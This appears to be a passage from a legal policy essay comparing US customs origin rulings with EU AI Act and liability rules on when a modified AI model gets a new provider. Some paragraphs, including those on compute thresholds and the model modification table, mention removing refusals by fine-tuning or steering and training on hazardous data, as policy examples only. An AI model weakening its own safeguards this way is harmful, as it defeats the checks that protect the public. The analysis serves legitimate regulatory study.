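The standard is harder to apply when someone rebuilds a finished product for a different job. In 2016 the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer wanted to offer the US Forest Service its KC-390, a twin-engine military transport, as a fire-fighting aircraft. Workers at a Boeing facility in Texas would remove the aerial refuelling equipment, armour, military radios, and self-protection and cargo-handling systems. They would alter the centre of the fuselage to fit a tank for fire retardant, with pumps, hydraulic lines and release doors. They would also reroute the landing gear's emergency system and give the crew new control panels. Because American procurement law restricts purchases from some countries, Embraer asked Customs which country would count as the converted aircraft's origin.

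U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Country of Origin* (2017) gives Brazil as the KC-390's country of origin. The KC-390 would arrive as a working aircraft, and its shape, wingspan, engines, speed, range and flight instruments would stay essentially the same. Its "fundamental identity" would therefore not change, and it would "still remain an airplane".

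The agency compared the conversion with earlier ones. In 1992 it had ruled that a Romanian trainer, the Yak 52, became a new product when workers in Russia took it apart and rebuilt it for aerobatics with a new engine and propeller and a heavier wing spar. In 1999 it ruled the same way on the Hawker 800XP, which an American factory built by adding engines, avionics and landing gear to an empty imported fuselage. But in 1997 it had decided that fitting lorries with satellite communications did not make them new products.

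The outcome for the KC-390 is defensible, but the argument that it would remain an airplane is too broad, because the Yak 52 also remained an airplane. If the agency had asked whether the KC-390 would remain a military transport, the answer would have been no. McKenna's reasoning about corks has the same weakness, since the result can depend on which noun the official chooses. The comparison with the Yak 52 is more convincing because it is based on whether the parts that matter most to how an aircraft flies have changed.

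### A general model fine-tuned for medicine

Suppose a company downloads a general language model, fine-tunes it on medical text and model answers to patients' questions, and sells it to clinics. The fine-tuning adds about 0.007% to the compute used to train the original model.

Under the reasoning of the aircraft ruling, the model still counts as the original developer's. Its architecture, size and language ability are the same, it worked when the company downloaded it, and it remains a language model. The medical training resembles the retardant tank, which was a real addition for a different job but didn't change how the aircraft flew. Uniroyal supports the same conclusion, since a developer that publishes weights for others to adapt has planned for fine-tuning, much as Uniroyal planned for soles to be added. To make a change comparable to the Yak 52's new spar and engine, the company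 might need to continue pre-training on trillions of tokens or add a component that processes X-rays.

Other customs cases give the company a better argument. In Ferrostaal (1987), a court found that galvanising gave sheet steel a new use, partly because buyers could substitute untreated steel for it in perhaps only 1% or 2% of cases. If clinics would almost never accept the original model in place of the medical one, the same reasoning would make the medical model new. In Data General (1982), the court held that programming a memory chip changed its character, and stressed the time and expertise involved. But that programming was permanent, while anyone can retrain the medical model. National Hand Tool (1992) favours the original developer, because the court held that heating tools changed the metal's microstructure but not the tools' character. Fine-tuning can likewise alter every weight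 in a model without much effect on what it does.

The aircraft ruling is probably the closest precedent, but it would be a poor guide for a safety regulator. Customs treated the removal of the armour and the self-protection system as unimportant because the aircraft would fly just as well without them. If medical training also made the model answer questions it used to refuse about dangerous pathogens, the change might be small relative to the whole model and still matter more than everything that stayed the same.

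### Three European standards

EU law mostly avoids the problem of choosing a noun by specifying what about a thing must change. But its standards have confusingly similar names and apply to different things.

*Significant change* is the Commission's standard for general-purpose models. It covers changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change in capabilities is enough even if it does not make the model more dangerous.

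*Substantial modification* is the standard for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

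Article 25 then determines who the provider is. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk after the change, and the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk also becomes its provider, for instance by turning a general chatbot into a recruiting tool. In both cases, the original provider must give the new one information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

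The *new-product test* comes from the EU's Blue Guide. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, sets out the test's three conditions. First, a modification must have changed the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk must have increased. Third, someone must supply the product or put it into service. The new manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

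| Standard | What it applies to | Point of comparison | Does risk have to change? | The medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation (US) | Goods | The article before processing | No | Probably still the original developer's |
| Significant change | General-purpose models | The original model | No | New if its medical capabilities improved enough |
| Substantial modification | High-risk AI systems | The initial conformity assessment | No, a new purpose is enough | Does not apply unless the original was part of a high-risk system |
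| New-product test | Products | The initial risk assessment | Yes | Depends on the added risk and on whether the assessment foresaw medical use |

If the company sells its medical model as part of a diagnostic tool that needs outside approval as a medical device, it will be the provider of a high-risk *system* whatever the model's status. It will have to test the tool for use in clinics, where most of the danger lies. The standard for models matters more for dangers that remain wherever the weights are used, such as the ability to provide information about pathogens, because someone else can download the weights and use them for another purpose.

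### Changes that somebody planned

The European tests for systems and products exclude changes foreseen in the original assessment. American courts have similarly given weight to an article's predetermined use. In both cases, the original maker's plans help determine whether later work counts as substantial.

CERRE points out that this gives the provider of a high-risk system a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment will cover more of its customers' later changes, so fewer customers will become providers. But a provider that foresees more changes also has to assess more of them, which makes this less of a loophole than it may seem. Uniroyal's plan for the soles, by contrast, added no such burden.

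CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification. It is less certain about a retailer that only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or adjusts the scoring through the vendor's own settings. It is also unsure what happens when the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

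Risk can change without a substantial modification of any one system. For example, one vendor recalibrates a system that scores hospital patients' surgical risk, within a plan it declared in advance. Another vendor's system uses those scores to determine when to alert ward staff, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

General-purpose chatbots pose a different problem because they have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. Hacker and Holweg take a strict view of Article 25(1)(c). In their example, a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system when its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether a company becomes a provider when staff rank the candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise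 CVs. It warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE's caution is more convincing, since a company can hardly carry out a conformity assessment every time an employee uses a chatbot.

CERRE's six recommendations ask the EU's AI Office to

- give criteria and worked examples for changes that affect compliance;
- say how far a system's purpose can change;
- explain how the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems;
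- separate testing and internal use from placing on the market;
- define what original and new providers owe each other;
- align definitions across EU laws.

Recital 97 exempts companies that modify a general-purpose model purely for their own processes. The exemption does not apply if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights, or if the model has systemic risk. CERRE notes that a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service for customers without anyone deciding that it should.

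The paper argues that routine updates should stay outside the substantial modification rules. This position suits Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the members that gave the series support or input, though they bear no responsibility for its content. But the paper also suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, a safeguard that would burden these companies.

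### A compute threshold and a search for risk

Article 25 covers modifications of high-risk systems, not of general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg argue that it should apply to models by analogy, because recital 109 refers to duties that follow from modifying or fine-tuning a model. Otherwise, they say, an organisation could take a model with systemic risk and fine-tune it on hate speech, and no one would have to evaluate the result. The original developer would not have to because it did not do the fine-tuning, and the organisation would not have to because a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

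Their analogy extends to branding, since Article 25(1)(a) makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on it. They would treat a firm that offers someone else's general-purpose model as "PromptCompany-GPT" as the model's provider, although the firm could avoid this by using an invented name with no link to itself. Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own model, so under this approach it would be the provider even if it had trained nothing. Customs law gives almost no weight to a new label. This difference makes sense because a label tells customers whom to hold responsible without changing where a product was made.

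For modifications, Hacker and Holweg consider three approaches. Regulators could treat every fine-tune as substantial until thorough testing shows that the risks are unchanged, which follows the purpose of the Act but would overwhelm small firms. They could treat small fine-tunes as insubstantial, which is simple but misses cheap and dangerous changes. The authors prefer to combine a compute threshold with a structured search for harm, which they call compute and consequence scanning. It works as follows:

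1. The modifier compares its compute with the original model's. If it used more than a third, it is presumed to be a provider.
2. Whatever the compute, the modifier goes through the ways the modified model could fail and the people each failure could hurt. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.
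3. If the search reveals a major new or increased risk, the modifier is a provider even if it used very little compute.

A modification that affects any risk relevant to the AI Act can trigger the ordinary duties of a model provider, but the heavier safety duties apply only if it affects systemic risk. Extensive evidence that the modification did no harm can prevent either set of duties from applying. A modification that reduces several risks and increases one also does not count as substantial if the reduced risks matter most for the model's intended purpose.

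The authors apply the test and find that new system prompts and document search usually don't change who the provider is, but a search system that draws on a nuclear agency's files might. Light fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data is insubstantial, but fine-tuning on biased data or hate speech is substantial at any scale. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is usually substantial too, and so is altering the weights to remove refusals. The medical company would become a provider if its search showed that the model was likely to give patients dangerous advice.

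This improves on using compute alone, because someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals would almost certainly find new risk if they searched honestly. But it has two weaknesses.

The paper's approach could treat too many people as providers. In one of its examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. According to the paper, the company would be a provider because the reports contained personal data, so a search would have revealed this risk. By that reasoning, a local newspaper that fine-tuned a small model on its own archive would also be a provider.

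This search could also miss the changes that are most important to catch. Hacker and Holweg reject a pure compute threshold partly because small, narrow fine-tunes can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. A search that starts from the training data and the intended use will not find a danger that neither suggests. Hacker and Holweg chose it over full testing because it is cheaper, but only tests of the finished model could reveal such dangers. The modifier also does the search itself and has a reason not to search too thoroughly.

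According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would have made a modifier a provider when its compute and the original model's together first crossed 10^25 FLOP. This rule would have closed the gap near that threshold in the final guidelines. Hacker and Holweg approved of it because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the safety duties by dividing development among themselves.

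Hacker and Holweg also want lawmakers to replace the choice between full duties and none. Substantial modifiers would evaluate risks in proportion to the change, while minor ones would do only the search and keep records. Small firms could use templates and codes of practice. Developers could deposit unmodified copies of their original models in a voluntary repository. If a developer had deposited nothing, a new law could presume that its model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise.

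### Liability for a modified model

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages a consumer's property or destroys a consumer's data. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer.

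Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification by reference to the applicable product-safety rules. Under the EU's general rules for consumer products, the change must not have been foreseen in the original risk assessment, it must alter the hazard or increase the risk, and the user must not have made it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act takes precedence as the more specific law. A new provider under the Act would then automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive if it met the directive's other conditions.

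A new manufacturer is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. The time limit for claims starts again when the modified product goes on sale. If the original model and the modification both contributed to the harm, both companies may be liable for all of it. Small companies have less paperwork under the AI Act, but their liability is not reduced. Discrimination and defamation fall outside the directive, so victims have to rely on national law, which often requires them to prove fault.

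A single definition for both laws would be convenient, but it would help victims only if it took account of risk. If courts borrowed the one-third rule, someone who removed a model's safeguards with 0.007% of its original compute would not be a manufacturer, and an injured person might have to prove negligence instead. The consumer-product rules would have covered the same change because it increased the risk. Article 3(23) also refers to a conformity assessment that general-purpose models do not undergo. In Tropicana (1992), an American court warned against applying the substantial transformation criteria identically to every customs statute, and European courts might do well to be equally cautious about using one definition for both laws.

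### The case for an open standard

The argument for judging each modification by its result has four premises:

1. The law names a maker for a purpose, such as telling shoppers where goods come from or ensuring that somebody tests a changed model.
2. Any fixed measure, whether of cost or of compute, will sometimes give an answer that defeats that purpose.
3. Officials who can consider the whole case will correct more of these errors than they introduce.
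4. Companies can plan around a known number more easily than they can fake a real difference in a product.

If all four hold, an open standard will put the duties on the right company more often than a threshold will.

The claims about purpose and fixed measures are sound. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals defeats the purpose of a compute threshold without crossing it, and a court can take that purpose into account. In Cyber Power, the government argued that the goods were still Chinese and therefore subject to the special American tariffs on Chinese goods. The court replied that those tariffs were meant to encourage companies to move production out of China, as this company had done.

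It is less clear that officials' judgment will produce fewer mistakes than a fixed measure. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Monochrome Laser Printers and Replacement Toner Cartridges* (2018) concerned printers assembled in the United States from about 1,100 parts from four Asian countries. Customs ruled that the printers came from Japan because their main circuit board and firmware did. Peterson objects that the parts had never formed anything resembling a printer in Japan. He also reports a suspicion that Customs uses "essence" reasoning to collect more tariffs on Chinese goods. Importers' lawyers have an interest in saying so, but an official with broad discretion can pursue a purpose other than the law's. An AI regulator might be tempted to treat local companies leniently or an unpopular company harshly.

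The argument that open standards are harder to game is partly right. The manufacturer in Cyber Power had to move machines to the Philippines and hire workers there, which is a real change. An official can also treat five small training runs as one large modification if a company split them up to stay below a threshold. But a company can still benefit from skillful drafting under an open standard. It can describe its fine-tune as the completion of something the original developer planned, much as lawyers argue over whether an upper is the essence of a shoe.

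### Unpredictable results and the price of certainty

American courts have held that putting filler sheets into a binder creates a new article, a photo album, but that drawing steel rod into wire does not. Tuttle reports that Customs considers the test hard to apply and thinks it provides little certainty. Peterson defends the test, arguing that business people can apply it intuitively and correctly in the vast majority of cases, and that targeted regulations could deal with new problems such as software. His defense is weaker for AI, because importers can consult more than a century of decisions, whereas the Commission's guidelines give no examples of significant change. An open standard would be least predictable in its early years, when companies would be deciding whether to modify models at all.

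Importers can reduce the uncertainty by asking for an advance ruling, a decision on described facts before the goods arrive, but the ruling can take months or years. Embraer applied in October 2016 and had its answer in just over four months. The applicant in the laser printer case waited nine months, as did Konica Minolta, the applicant in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Certain Multifunction Printer Products* (2016). Sierra Wireless, which makes network equipment, applied in October 2013 about a product whose software was at issue. The ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Gateway Products* (2018), came out more than four years later, after a meeting and three further submissions. The company may have caused some of that delay, but most AI models stay in use for less than four years.

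Outside lawyers represented the applicants in all of these cases except Embraer's, where a business development director wrote the letter. Peterson, who argues such cases for a living, says the quality of advocacy affects the outcome, though four cases are too few to show that having a lawyer helps. A large AI company could pay for a detailed argument that its modification was insignificant, while a five-person firm with the same facts would probably guess whether its modification was significant, or give up the project.

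Publishing rulings answers part of this objection. Customs publishes its procurement rulings with the facts and reasoning, so later applicants can use arguments that others paid to develop. Interested parties can also challenge a ruling in court within 30 days. The AI Office could do the same for modified models, with trade secrets removed and a firm deadline for its answer. If it missed the deadline, the modifier could rely on its own documented judgement until the office replied.

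Advance rulings would be harder to give for models than for aircraft. Embraer could describe its conversion before starting work, and Customs could tell from the description that the wings and engines would stay the same. Nobody can reliably predict from a training plan how a model will behave, but if the office waited for the finished model, the modifier would already have paid for the training. A two-stage ruling would be a reasonable compromise. The office would give a provisional answer based on the original model, the data and the planned compute, and make it binding if the finished model passed agreed tests.

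Even a binding ruling would bind only some authorities. In Acetris (2020), a US appeals court held that Customs' origin rulings do not bind the government agencies that buy the goods. Similarly, a ruling from the AI Office would not bind the Court of Justice or a national court hearing a claim for damages. A company could have a letter confirming that it was not the provider of a model and still be held liable in court as its manufacturer.

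## Fixed lists of operations that do or do not count

Many trade agreements list the changes that give a product a new origin, so importers who can't wait months for a ruling can look up the answer. A regulator could write a similar list for changes to AI models.

### A watch and its headings

Tariff shift rules use the numbering of the Harmonized System, a catalogue of goods that most countries use for their customs tariffs. The system had 96 chapters and 1,241 headings in the 1990s, according to LaNasa's paper in Weiler and colleagues. Within a chapter, the headings usually run from less to more processed goods. The iron and steel chapter, for instance, goes from pig iron (72.01) through bars and rods to wire (72.17).

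Watches are in chapter 91. An ordinary finished watch falls under heading 91.02, its movement under 91.08, its case under 91.11 and its strap under 91.13. NAFTA's rule for watches required the foreign materials to come from a different chapter. Suppose a Mexican factory assembled watches from Swiss movements, Chinese cases and Mexican straps. The movements and cases changed heading when they became part of a watch, but they stayed in chapter 91, so the watch did not qualify for the lower tariff. To qualify, as Conconi and colleagues explain, the factory had to buy its movements, cases and straps within the trading area. It could still import the glass (chapter 70) and the battery (chapter 85). It could use foreign parts from heading 91.14, which covers other watch parts, if the watch had enough regional value content.

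If the rule had required only a change of heading, the watch with the Swiss movement would have qualified. Drafters can therefore make a tariff shift rule much stricter just by replacing "heading" with "chapter".

An example in the Federal Register (1994) shows how easy the test can be to apply. A Mexican factory makes rubberised thread (heading 56.04) from Taiwanese yarn (55.09) and Malaysian rubber thread (40.07). For goods in headings 56.02 to 56.05, the rule requires the foreign materials to be classified outside that group. Both materials are, so the thread counts as Mexican, and nobody has to calculate its value or discuss its character.

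However, the Harmonized System was designed to classify goods and compile statistics, not to determine origin. Drawing steel rod into wire changes the heading, but an American court held that it was not a substantial transformation. Freezing fresh vegetables also changes the heading, so NAFTA required a change of chapter for vegetables. Such corrections can become very detailed. The dairy rule in *NAFTA Annex 401* excludes changes from individual tariff items, such as 1901.90.30A.

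### Required processes and minimal operations

Other lists specify the work a producer must do. Under a yarn-forward rule, for instance, a shirt qualifies only if the spinning, weaving and sewing all take place within the trading area. For most clothing, the agreement between the United States and Jordan requires only that the whole garment be assembled in one of the two countries. A shirt sewn in Jordan from Indian fabric would meet that requirement but fail a yarn-forward rule.

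The same agreement shows how arbitrary a process list can look. Imported cotton fabric can gain a new origin if a mill dyes it, prints it and carries out at least two of nine finishing operations. A mill that dyes, prints and bleaches the fabric does not change its origin, but it would if it also shrank the fabric.

Lists of *minimal operations* name work that never gives a product a new origin by itself, even if its tariff heading changes. They typically include simple packing, preservation, mixing and assembly. "Simple" is hard to define, because mixing chemicals or assembling a machine can add a great deal of value. LaNasa's remedy is to write exceptions for the kinds of mixing and assembly that do count.

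### Who writes the lists

Trade negotiators write these lists, often with help from the industries concerned. Conconi and colleagues report that this gives companies influence, because negotiators can please particular producers by setting a different rule for each product, and may not understand the technology well enough to do without industry's advice. LaNasa adds that a court applying an open standard hears both sides on the facts of a real case, whereas the drafters of a list may hear from only one side and have no neutral judge.

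In 1989, the European Communities ruled that a computer chip came from the place where its maker carried out diffusion, a step in forming the circuit. European companies did this step in Europe and sent the chips abroad for assembly and testing. Japanese companies did diffusion outside Europe and assembled and tested the chips in Europe. The rule therefore counted the European companies' chips as European but not their Japanese competitors' chips, even though assembly and testing came later and could add more value.

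A photocopier rule from the same year stated that fitting an optical system did not give a copier a new origin, but did not explain what would. LaNasa writes that the rule was meant to deny American origin to copiers that the Japanese company Ricoh assembled in the United States, so that European anti-dumping duties on Ricoh's Japanese copiers would also apply to them.

There is also statistical evidence of lobbying beyond these cases, which could be unusually bad ones. *Rules of Origin as Export Subsidies* (Cadot, Estevadeordal and Suwa-Eisenmann, 2004) estimates how political pressure affected NAFTA's rules. Its results suggest that American makers of materials and parts lobbied for strict rules on the products made from them, which gave these suppliers a captive market in Mexico. The estimates are probably rough because the paper measures strictness with a qualitative index. Companies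 in the same industry can also want different rules. During the NAFTA negotiations, Canon lobbied for a more permissive photocopier rule than Xerox wanted.

### A list for models

AI has no equivalent of the Harmonized System used in customs, but researchers have sorted modifications in ways that a regulator could use. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish operations that cannot substantially change a model's behaviour, techniques that affect only the system around the model, and alterations to the model itself. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) suggest several criteria for deciding when a developer who modifies a model should have duties.

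The table is an illustrative customs-style list based on these ideas. The last column shows which parts have support from a source.

| Operation | Does it count? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the file format | Never | The model behaves the same | Pacchiardi and colleagues on the effect |
| Using different hardware or faster algorithms, with identical outputs | Never | The model behaves the same | Pacchiardi and colleagues on the effect |
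| Changing prompts or adding tools | Never, for the model | Only the system changes | Pacchiardi and colleagues on the effect |
| Adding a modality, such as images | Always | Tests of the original did not cover the new kind of input or output | Illustration only |
| Training on data from a listed hazardous field, such as chemical weapons | Always | A little data may add a dangerous skill | A possible criterion in Williams and colleagues |
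| Knowingly weakening a regulated model's safeguards | Always | The original's safety may depend on them | Proposed by Williams and colleagues |
| Other fine-tuning, or removing knowledge | After a second test | The effect depends on the data and method | Illustration only |
| Quantisation, or pruning (deleting parts of the network) | After a second test | Ability usually falls, but safeguards may weaken too | Illustration only |

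The second test could be the compute ratio or a comparison of how the two models behave.

Several of these classifications are open to dispute. Prompts and tools don't change a model's weights, but they can make it much more useful, including to criminals. Williams and colleagues cite a study of such techniques and fine-tuning, most of which improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Leaving prompts off the list makes sense only if other rules cover the finished system. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat *steering*, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, as leaving the model unmodified. Someone could use steering to suppress a model's refusals without changing its weights, and the list would not count this as a modification.

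The entry for hazardous data has the opposite problem. A company that wants its model to refuse questions about nerve agents may need to train it on such questions, and the list would make the company a provider even though the training was meant to make the model safer. An exception for safety training would help, but an official would have to judge whether the training had that purpose. Williams and colleagues also point out that data on biological weapons may be impossible to separate from ordinary biological data.

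Modality is the closest equivalent in AI models to a tariff heading, the category used to classify goods for customs, and it is fairly easy to check. But if the list counted adding a modality as making a new model, a student who added image input to a tiny language model would also become a provider, unless the list applied only to original models above a certain size.

The EU already uses triggers of this kind, but for retesting. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves, using criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They justify their choices in a document that they give to the AI Office. This is a better use for a list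 than deciding who the provider is, because an unnecessary trigger only wastes an automated test, while an unnecessary entry in the table would impose a provider's obligations on the company.

### Who answers for smaller modifications

Most fine-tuning would not count as making a new model under any rule a regulator is likely to adopt, but someone still has to deal with the dangers it creates. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three approaches to those dangers. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by building software around it. There are many such developers. The sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

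Regulators could require modifiers themselves to register, update the original model's documentation, test the modified model, repair its safeguards, report incidents and adopt internal policies. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. But the costs would fall hardest on small firms, and many modifiers might ignore the rules, expecting no enforcement. Some would also lack the access or information to find the risks they had created. In one study the paper cites, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened models' safeguards. The paper's ideal is to regulate modifiers only if their changes are likely enough to make the risk unacceptable and if regulating them, as well as the original developer, would meaningfully reduce that risk.

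**Placing duties on the original developer.** The paper suggests that original developers could have to

- test whether likely modifications would increase the risk, and leave a safety margin for them;
- vet customers before letting them modify the model;
- block fine-tuning above a set amount, such as 10% of the original's compute, or check it more closely;
- monitor fine-tuning on their own servers and withdraw access if a customer breaks the rules;
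- name forbidden modifications in the licence;
- tell modifiers about the model's abilities and limits.

Many developers already do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. But the regulator might be unable to act against the modifier. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade only the parent to do. Cautious developers might ban harmless modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring. The most serious problem is that many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

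The paper cites precedents from other industries. In the EU, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Food businesses must record who supplied each product and who received it. The food rule would suit open-weight models better because it doesn't depend on the supplier controlling its customers. It would also create the record of earlier changes that is missing when several firms modify a model in turn.

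Instead of adding new regulation, governments could clarify how liability law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with harms that nobody predicted, but only after they happen, and victims may struggle to prove which developer was careless. Guidance lets governments test requirements before making them compulsory, but small modifiers might not follow it.

The paper recommends combining these approaches in stages. Governments should publish guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Any rules for original developers should require them to work out which modifications would make the risk unacceptable and guard against those where feasible. Governments should also monitor incidents, and regulate modifiers directly if the other measures are not enough. The paper acknowledges that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", which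 helps to explain its cautious approach.

They also sketch how a regulator could identify the modifiers that need direct duties:

1. If the regime does not already cover the original model, the modifier has no duties.
2. If it does, and the modifier knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, the duties apply.
3. Otherwise, they apply if the modifier has another reason to think the risk may be unacceptable. Examples are a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

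These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had adequately reduced it. For heavy use of compute, the paper suggests starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models into the regime, which it describes as very high. Under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10^24 FLOP. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of one-third of the original's training compute would be about 170 times higher.

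This approach would cover someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's refusals in an afternoon, but not the shop with its returns policy. The first step has a weakness in cases like Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it may well be below that level. If so, and if the regime covered only models with systemic risk, Cursor would have no duties as a modifier, even though Composer 2 could be above the threshold. Asking whether the regime would cover either the original or the modified model would fix this.

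EU law does not clearly settle who is responsible below the one-third line. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise the importance of cooperating with modifiers, but that wording is in the recitals, not the commitments. The most sensible division would hold the original provider responsible for modifications it could foresee, and anyone who knowingly removed safeguards responsible for removing them. Before releasing an open-weight model, the provider would have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. If the model is too dangerous in that state, a licence condition won't make it safe. Liability law would still cover accidental damage that nobody could have foreseen.

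### Changes approved in advance

A company can sometimes get its own list of changes approved before making them. The AI Act allows this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Under Article 43(4), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. A recruiting system could therefore keep learning from new applications without another assessment, as long as it changed only in the ways its provider had described.

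The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fuller procedure for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. For instance, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans could plan to retrain it for a new scanner and release the new version only if it still found at least a fixed share of the tumours in a test set.

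Regulators of medicines and aircraft also sort changes by risk, as Williams and colleagues describe. A drug company in the EU or Britain can make a minor change by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for a major one. A firm that fits new wingtips to an aircraft must obtain a certificate covering their effect on the whole aircraft, and an extensive redesign may require certification as a new type. Assessing a change's effect on the whole system would be a good principle for AI too, since training a model on harmless-looking data can affect unrelated behaviour.

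Approving fine-tuning in advance without testing the result is probably not possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether a provider could calculate how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and allow for that before release. They know of no technique for doing this and doubt that one will appear soon. They explain that deep learning generally offers no guarantee that a developer can anticipate the changes before seeing the new data. An FDA-style plan avoids some of this difficulty because the company promises to test each new version instead of predicting how it will turn out.

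The tests have to be repeated after every training run, because the same procedure can succeed once and fail the next time. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers. They used four amounts of training data and repeated each combination of model and data amount 59 times with different random seeds, for 2,124 runs in all. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five missed the required score and several did little better than guessing. A regulator that approved this procedure after one good run would have missed how often it fails.

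Repeating the training can show how reliable a procedure is, but it takes many runs. A procedure that fails 5% of the time has a just under 5% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row (0.95 to the 59th power), so a company would need about 59 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. For the earlier one-day fine-tune on a single chip, this would cost about $2,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Training Composer 2 another 58 times would be impractical for Cursor. Choi and colleagues also had a clear score to aim for, whereas nobody has a complete test for everything dangerous that a general-purpose model might do.

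Original developers could still publish limited change plans for their models. A plan might limit the number of training tokens, exclude data from hazardous fields and specify safety tests for the result. A modifier who followed the plan and passed the tests would have no further duties. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a modifier shows that its model stays within the original developer's *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The main obstacle to such plans is that the original developer would take on more responsibility, so it would have little reason to write a generous one unless the law rewarded it.

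### How a model list would fail

LaNasa warns that drafters can hardly write a process rule for every product or keep the rules up to date as technology changes. AI techniques change faster than most manufacturing processes. A list drafted in 2022 would probably not have mentioned the large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Cursor used for Composer 2. Drafters can keep a list current for longer by describing effects instead of techniques. For example, the entry "any conversion that leaves the outputs identical" would cover future file formats. Dangerous changes are much harder to describe this way because there is no equally simple test for them.

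Lobbying would be hard to avoid because AI companies know the most about the techniques on the list. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers would benefit if the list exempted that service but counted the same training on downloaded weights. Customers who wanted to avoid taking on a provider's duties would then have to buy from that company, much as NAFTA's rules pushed Mexican factories towards American suppliers. Developers of open-weight models would lobby for the opposite. The AI Office could at least publish who asked for each entry and invite their competitors to respond.

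People can also evade a list by making changes it doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues warn that if regulators target only certain techniques, such as fine-tuning, people may develop others that increase risk. Someone who wanted a model to help with biological weapons could train it on ordinary research papers that teach the same skills as the listed data. Manufacturers have similarly redesigned goods to fit a more convenient tariff heading. A clause against circumvention could catch such cases, but LaNasa points out that it would bring back the detailed, uncertain inquiries that lists are meant to replace. Evasion matters less for changes of file format or hardware that leave every output the same, since a modifier gains nothing dangerous from them.

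## Measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed

A regulator could give the original and the modified model the same tests and measure how differently they perform, rather than use a list that classifies the modification before anyone has looked at the result. This would quantify the significant change that the Commission's standard requires.

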